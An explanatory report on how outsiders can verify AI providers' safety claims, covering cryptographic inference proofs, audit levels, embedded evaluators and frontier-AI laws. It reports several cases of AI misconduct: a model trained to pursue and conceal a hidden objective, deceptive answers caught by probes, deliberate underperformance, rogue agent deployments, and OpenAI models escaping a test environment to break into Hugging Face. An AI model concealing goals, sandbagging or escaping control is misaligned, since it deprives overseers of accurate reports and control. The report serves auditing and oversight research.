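Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Solberg's Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a calculation on 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve. According to Solberg, it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

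| System | Model | Graphics processor | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 388.3 s for one run | 2.36 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | H100 | 58.8 s for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | About 21 s | Yes |

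The rows are not directly comparable because the systems prove different amounts of work on different chips. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choice of tokens and the point at which the model stopped. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. An optional setting covers every token of a stored answer but applies a looser test. Neither setting checks random sampling. FlashProve is faster when it handles requests in batches. With 24 requests per batch, it proves about 111 tokens per second, or 1,024 tokens about every nine seconds.

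Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. Proving all of the clinic's roughly 10,000 dosage questions a year would cost about $640 if each question, with its instructions and answer, came to that length. A nurse wouldn't want to wait a minute and a half for the proof, but it could arrive after the answer and go into the clinic's records. For a closed model, price is therefore a smaller obstacle than keeping the weights secret. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs without zero knowledge would reveal the weights, and this one clinic would produce that many in two years.

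### Checking only part of the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a protocol that needs much less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, and the clinic picks one number in the output at random. The provider reveals the values and weights that produced that number, and the clinic recomputes it. The clinic then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the question.

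On the same machine and model as the zkLLM test, the provider needed about 6 milliseconds and the clinic about 12. The proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the weights and intermediate values.

This protocol also gives a weaker guarantee. It is designed to catch a provider that runs a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one. In the experiments it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, and all of the researchers' attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But if a provider altered a single value in a layer 4,096 values wide, checking one random path would have at most a one in 4,096 chance of catching it. The clinic would need to check at least about 12,300 paths to catch it 95% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against every kind of cheating on language models as an open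 problem.

Another shortcut is to prove some layers in full and skip the others. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this approach to models from GPT-2 up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the result for the largest model comes from a single run. If the clinic checks a random half of the layers, a provider that falsifies one layer will go undetected half the time.

*Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model, instead has the customer's computer check the server's work as the answer arrives. The server only runs the model. To check Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the customer's computer stores 3.3 GB of data.

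### Proving a test score about the same weights

A provider can prove a test score in much the same way as an answer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the order of events. The auditor fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores, and the provider commits to the weights θ. Only then does the auditor reveal the test questions *S*. The provider runs the model on them and proves that the score is

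*v* = *L*(*f*_θ(*S*)),

where *f*_θ is the model with those weights and *L* is the scoring rule. The provider can't tune the model to the questions, because it has already committed to the weights. If the proof that comes with a nurse's answer in December refers to the same commitment, the clinic knows that the model with that score produced the answer.

The scoring rule has to be a formula, such as the probability the model assigns to a correct answer. If pharmacists must judge whether a dose is dangerous, the provider can prove that the committed model produced each answer, but the clinic has to trust the pharmacists' grading. The provider also sees the questions during the test, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. A provider can still withhold a bad score.

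Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test would take 131 seconds to generate on one A100 graphics processor and less than half a second to check. They added up the times for the main parts of the calculation, using artificial inputs, and did not time a complete proof. The clinic's 30,000 questions would take far longer.

zkLLMPoT proves nothing about how the provider trained the model, even though its name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training". Proving how training was done requires a proof of each step. According to Liang and colleagues, ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, needed 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, a newer system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step to prove a light form of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.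 At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. A regulator might want such a proof to confirm which data went into a model, but the clinic doesn't need one to check a dosage error rate.

### Bad tests, missing filters and unsafe weights

Like a chip's signature, a rerun or a proof can confirm a score on a poor test as easily as on a good one. Either can also succeed when the weights are unsafe. If a model has a backdoor, the proofs of its dangerous answers are still valid, because the model computed those answers correctly.

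These proofs also cover only the language model's calculation. They don't show that the provider's filter checked the answer before the nurse saw it, or that the drug reference was up to date. A provider could in principle prove that the filter ran too, if it committed to the filter and included it in the calculation. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so the clinic needs to see it, or at least a commitment to it. Otherwise the provider could delete the instruction to ask for a patient's age and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

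### The cryptography behind the proofs

A proof is hard to forge only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The proofs in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) are secure only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or solve the *discrete logarithm problem*, which means working out from the result alone how many times someone repeated a certain operation. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so Wang's proofs would not be secure against one. Sable and FlashProve build their commitments from hash functions, an approach that Xia and colleagues consider plausibly safe from quantum computers.

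A clinic that keeps proofs for years should plan for one of these assumptions to fail. Someone could then forge a proof and give it an old date. If the clinic records a hash of each proof in a public log when the proof arrives, it can later show that the proof existed before anyone knew how to forge one.

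## Auditors with access inside the company

A cryptographic proof can show which model answered a nurse's question, but not whether the auditor asked enough questions about children or whether the provider hid an earlier failure. Someone who could read the provider's test records and question its staff might find out. The clinic will never get that access, so an auditor has to investigate on its behalf and report a conclusion, usually without sharing most of the evidence. The pharmacist then has to decide whether to rely on this auditor, given the access the auditor had, instead of judging directly whether the chatbot is safe.

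Judging an audit is in some ways easier than judging the AI system itself. A pharmacist can't assess a model's training records, but can ask who paid the auditor, how long the audit took and which requests the provider refused. Relying on an audit also adds a new source of error, because even a competent and honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the provider shows it the wrong evidence.

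### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
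| AAL-2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety cases, incident records, staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems it didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Computing records show no hidden training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised chips |
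| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, inspections at short notice | Chip signatures and cryptographic logs confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and relies mostly on the company's statements for everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and compares release checklists with what staff say happened. At AAL-3, auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds several independent teams, unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers, and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering.

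Audits at the first two levels are much better at finding mistakes than lies. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Suppose half of all providers that make the clinic's safety claim meet it, and a quarter of the others would deceive an auditor. If the auditor catches 80% of honest failures but no deception, the pharmacist should be about 71% sure after a clean report that the provider complies, compared with 83% if she ignored the possibility of deception.

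No clinic would pay $1 million for an audit, but if 2,000 clinics split the cost, each would pay $500. They might still need two audits, because their provider may only have built a chatbot on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues, who designed the scale for companies that develop leading models, argue that an audit of such a provider is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

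### A correct audit of the wrong thing

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of *abstraction error*, their term for a correct finding about one part of a company that leads people to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer typically runs many models, including cheaper versions, custom versions for particular customers and internal versions with fewer restrictions. Suppose the auditor tests the clinic's chatbot on the provider's main model and finds one dangerous answer per 10,000. If the provider sends 30% of questions to a cheaper model that gives dangerous answers ten times as often, the clinic gets 3.7 per 10,000, even though the auditor's figure was correct for the main model.

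*Configuration drift* occurs when auditors test the right model, but in settings that differ from those customers get or that the provider later changes, for example in an unannounced update.

A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts works correctly. For example, a patient database might correctly record a child's weight as 44 pounds, and a chatbot might correctly calculate doses from kilograms. If the provider connects them without converting the units, the child gets more than twice the right dose. An auditor who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong.

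The fourth kind concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

These errors are the main reason the paper recommends auditing whole companies. That makes sense for a regulator, but it might not help the pharmacist, because an audit of a company's security and decision-making may not include any questions about medicines.

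### Confirming that the audited model is the deployed one

An auditor with inside access can collect answers directly from the version it audits, which gives it an independent reference that outside testers of closed models lack. It can then ask the same questions through an ordinary customer account and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind at AAL-2.

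The method works best for detecting changes to a model's weights. Researchers have hardly studied whether it can reliably detect changes to system prompts, filters or the software that speeds up answers. An auditor can look up those settings in the company's records, but someone has to check them again later because they can change.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose certificates that lapse. Each would specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and list the changes that require a new review. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly. Auditors would return for major releases and examine slower-changing matters, such as management, once or twice a year. The clinic could then see in December that the October certificate no longer applied. The field hasn't yet agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review.

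### Looking for hidden objectives from the inside

Outside tests are weakest on absence claims. Seth and Sankarapu cite two experiments in which access to a model's internals or training data helped.

In the first, a blind auditing game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted its training system would score highly, including things no user would want, and not to disclose this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

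Results from only four teams are weak evidence about the value of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. All three teams with access succeeded, but at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 37%. At that rate, a clean report would lower a pharmacist's estimate of the chance that the chatbot secretly favours one manufacturer's drugs only from 10% to about 6.5%. The planted objective may also have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers had taught it partly through specially written documents that remained in the training data. If a model picked up an objective by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

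Still, games like this are the best available way to estimate how often auditors miss a hidden objective. A regulator could ask auditors to play several, each with a different hidden objective, before relying on their reports.

The second experiment used a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes while it writes an answer. If *h* is the list of those numbers, the probe calculates

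*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

and flags the answer as deceptive if *s* is above a threshold. Researchers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples of honest and deceptive answers. They then tested the probe on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. It separated honest from deceptive answers with a score between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers by mistake, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

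A false alarm rate of 1% is a problem when deception is rare. If 30 of the clinic's 30,000 test answers were deceptive, the probe would catch about 29 of them and also flag about 300 honest ones. An auditor could check the flagged answers by hand, but might not be able to tell which were deceptive, since a deceptive answer may look sensible. The probe also wouldn't help with ordinary mistakes, such as getting a child's dose wrong, because they don't involve deception.

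An auditor with only API access can't use probes, because probes need the model's internal numbers. Seth and Sankarapu note that independent verifiers don't have access to those numbers under current rules. Working inside a company may slightly affect the model's behaviour. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Transluce found models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

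### Who controlled the audits of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done much of the auditing inside companies so far. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025). Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic showed METR the full and redacted drafts and answered follow-up questions, and both organisations revised their documents several times as a result.

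The broadest exercise was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the company monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

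The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withhold non-public facts about themselves. Until they had approved any of those facts for publication, they could also leave the project without anyone announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and says that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. This admission is unusually frank, and it gives readers good reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from what the report omits.

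Pressure for deeper access grew over the summer, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access data about the relevant infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. METR had more success in March, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

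Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe both visits and propose making such arrangements permanent. Evaluators would work in the company's offices with the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, from which the company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board. By the time the proposal appeared in September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised something similar.

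Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first results appeared in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

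METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI started more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and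 what OpenAI refused.

A team of six from Apollo Research will be embedded at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's contract limits what it can report from conversations. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined.

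Critics say this is far less than OpenAI promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

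Government institutes also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then fixed. Governments tend to test for risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. They rarely publish much, though the UK institute publishes more than most. Companies usually give access voluntarily, so an institute that upset a company could lose its access.

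| Assessment | Who chose the scope | Who could edit or block publication | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, after discussion with the companies | Companies could withhold facts about themselves or leave unannounced, but not veto the report | A full report, but not METR's private report to each company |
| METR at Anthropic, October | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Conclusions, and a list of the important evidence withheld |
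| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Both, with OpenAI deciding on extra access | OpenAI can request redactions, and the contract bars results on internal-only models | A report to come, on released models only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Both, covering four agreed questions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports to come |
| Government institutes | Often the institute | Usually confidential agreements | Usually little |

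Older arrangements gave companies more control. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, it had API access for ten working days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

Most of this work concerns dangers inside AI companies, such as agents that evade monitoring. That is a sensible priority for the public, but the pharmacist couldn't use any of it to find out how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong.

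Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, given enough investment. Parts of it arrived roughly on time, since METR was already seeing internal models and confidential documents at four companies in the spring. But a full AAL-2 audit would also cover company practices broadly and confirm that the audited model was the deployed one, and most assessments in 2026 dealt with one topic. Their forecast for AAL-3, "possibly early 2027" if large investments began soon, now looks too early. AAL-3 would require access to every model and the authority to examine anything, while OpenAI's assessors still have to ask permission for each addition.

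### Who pays the auditor, and who checks it

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or overlooked huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least ten of them to stay within the lower limit, and there may not be ten leading AI developers willing to hire it.

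Auditors who don't charge a company can still depend on it in other ways. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs, and METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. But METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Access may matter more to an evaluator than money, because it can't test a model without access.

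Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, and the businesses that use AI in high-risk settings. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence yet about which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose one. But for AAL-3, they say the money has to come from someone other than the company under audit.

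The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and staff should wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. These rules are hard to follow because the field is small and many experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading models. They suggest letting recent company employees work on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit.

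Accreditation would let customers distinguish competent auditors from incompetent ones. The proposed scheme would have a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has already published a standard, AEF-1, which covers disclosure of conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Transluce says it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

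An accredited auditor can still do a bad job, so Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would set standards, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access to see whether the two agree. That would be especially useful where the company has redacted the evidence, because readers can't check the reasoning. The paper proposes giving several governments a say in who runs the body, and reserving many board seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

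### Do audits create false confidence?

Accountants have long complained of an "expectations gap" between the public, who believe a clean audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. People could easily misunderstand AI audits in the same way. The clinic's provider might put "independently audited" on its website without mentioning that the auditor spent three weeks on a different version and believed what the company said about the rest.

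Auditors who work inside a company may also come to like it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Keeping auditors away from staff would therefore protect their independence but limit what they understand, so rotating them between companies might be a better compromise.

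The usual reply is that every audit should state its level, its scope and the conditions under which it lapses. This helps people who read the report, but many customers will see only the badge. A stronger reply is that inside evaluators have sometimes published conclusions that the company can't have wanted. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) said that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. A favourable report is worth more from an auditor that has also published unfavourable ones. The pharmacist can check an auditor's record for this without understanding the technical work.

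Many people in this debate have something to gain from it. The 2026 paper that proposed the assurance levels has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could benefit if more companies commissioned audits. Among the critics, Chiodo audits AI companies and Edwards directs a consultancy.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recommends work that Apollo itself does, but readers can assess its main argument without trusting Apollo. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before a final model was ready for release, so evaluators who saw only the final version could not have caught it.

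## Legal duties, penalties and insiders who report

The evaluators who investigated OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face could examine only what the company agreed to show them, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand evidence without its agreement. He announced a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

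California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also covers deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The state still has to prove its allegations. A law can therefore make a false safety claim cost a company more than the claim earns, in addition to forcing the company to produce evidence.

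### When a false claim pays

Suppose the clinic's provider knows that its chatbot misses the advertised limit on dangerous answers, and expects the false claim to bring in an extra $2 million in profit. Let *G* be this gain, *p* the chance that the authorities detect and prove the lie, and *F* the penalty. On average, lying pays unless

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If the penalty is $10 million, the provider loses money on average by lying when the chance of detection is above 20%. If the penalty is $1 million, the provider profits from lying even if the authorities always catch it.

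This assumes that honest companies never pay the penalty. If an honest provider would face it with probability *q*, perhaps because a court misreads a test result, the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*.

If a provider faces a $10 million penalty, with a 30% chance of paying it after a lie and a 15% chance after an honest claim, honesty lowers its expected penalty by only $1.5 million, so it still does better by lying.

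The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest companies, which lowers *q*, but also gives dishonest ones a defence, which lowers *p*.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can incur it, and they take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The fine alone would rarely deter a company from lying to win a large contract, though one scheme may involve several violations, and losing customers' trust may cost the company far more than the fine.

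### What five sets of rules require

Laws in New York and Illinois closely resemble SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's RAISE Act its current form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first of the three laws to require independent audits. The main duties in all three fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

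| Rules | What the company must produce | What the public does not see | Who checks | What an ordinary user can see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Article 55) and its code of practice | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incident reports | The full framework and model reports | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
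| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | State officials, but no required auditor | Framework and model reports, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
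| Illinois's act, from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit | The same, plus the unredacted audit report | An auditor the company hires, and state officials | The same, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Not set out in the deadlines | The auditor and a board committee | A roadmap for safety controls | None, because the pledges are voluntary |

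The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk uses follow a separate timetable. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

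The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They also normally have to use independent outside evaluators. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company that responds to a demand with misleading information. These powers matter more to a verifier than the published summaries do, because the company doesn't choose what the Commission asks for.

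California relies more on what companies choose to write. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because AI companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Each new or substantially modified model needs a report that summarises its catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. But each company describes in its own framework when a modification is large enough to need a new report. None of the three state laws requires companies to name the exact model snapshot they tested.

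Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between satisfying a law and giving outsiders enough access to check the underlying claim. They judge that the access needed to check claims under Article 55 is partly achievable, but that independent verifiers don't currently have the access needed to check claims under SB 53. They say California "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" when it replaced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required third parties to assess safety. That is a little harsh, since SB 53 includes fines and a ban on false statements, but it doesn't require an outside auditor to review the evidence before a company publishes its summary.

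According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York amended its legislation to bring it into line with California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The state's new office can also write rules and consider requiring further reports, so it could later ask for evidence that the legislature didn't think of.

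### The Illinois audits

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois's audit duty has no counterpart in California or New York. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

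The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency duties. These include following its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can still pass. The audit also covers the ban on false statements, so a careful auditor should compare the company's public claims about catastrophic risk with its internal records. This comparison is the most useful part of the audit for outsiders, who can read the claims but not the records.

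The law requires auditors to be competent, but it doesn't create a body to license them. Other states have started to address this, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors and will ban unregistered ones from working, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

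### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

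The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and those standards will be the companies' own. The deadlines don't cover finishing or publishing an audit. One advantage of the Accord over the Illinois law is that auditors should be in place a year sooner. A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor could also face action under ordinary consumer-protection law.

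### What reaches the clinic

The pharmacist would learn very little about dosage errors from any of these rules. The state laws concern *catastrophic risk*, which would not include a single fatal dosage error. They define it as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape control.

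If the clinic's provider built its chatbot on another company's model, the provider probably isn't a large frontier developer. The pharmacist could read the underlying developer's framework and model report and, from 2028, a redacted Illinois audit, but none of these documents would have to include an error rate for medicines. If the developer broke the law, the clinic couldn't sue under the New York or Illinois act, because both rule out private lawsuits. Only the state's attorney general can seek the main penalties.

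### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds a low one.

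For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

Widespread lawbreaking is one explanation, but many of the employers may not have used such software. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software qualifies, so others may have decided that theirs didn't. Some may have posted a report where the students couldn't find it. An employer with a poor impact ratio also had a reason not to publish it, since it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

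These explanations lead to very different estimates of compliance. If 10% of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 that posted audits were 46% of those required to post them. If half used covered tools, only 9% complied. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or had no duty to post, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's telephone line misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software.

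Given the comptroller's figures, it is hard to believe that the low rate of posting was entirely innocent, although the "potential" violations may have explanations, and 32 companies can't represent the whole city. The figures also show why complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. Applicants usually learn about the software from the notice, so they are less likely to complain about an employer that leaves it out.

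The fines were probably not the main weakness. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer more than $500,000. But the fines do little to deter employers if the chance of detection is close to zero. An employer that would gain $20,000 by skipping the audit can expect to profit unless that chance is above about 4%.

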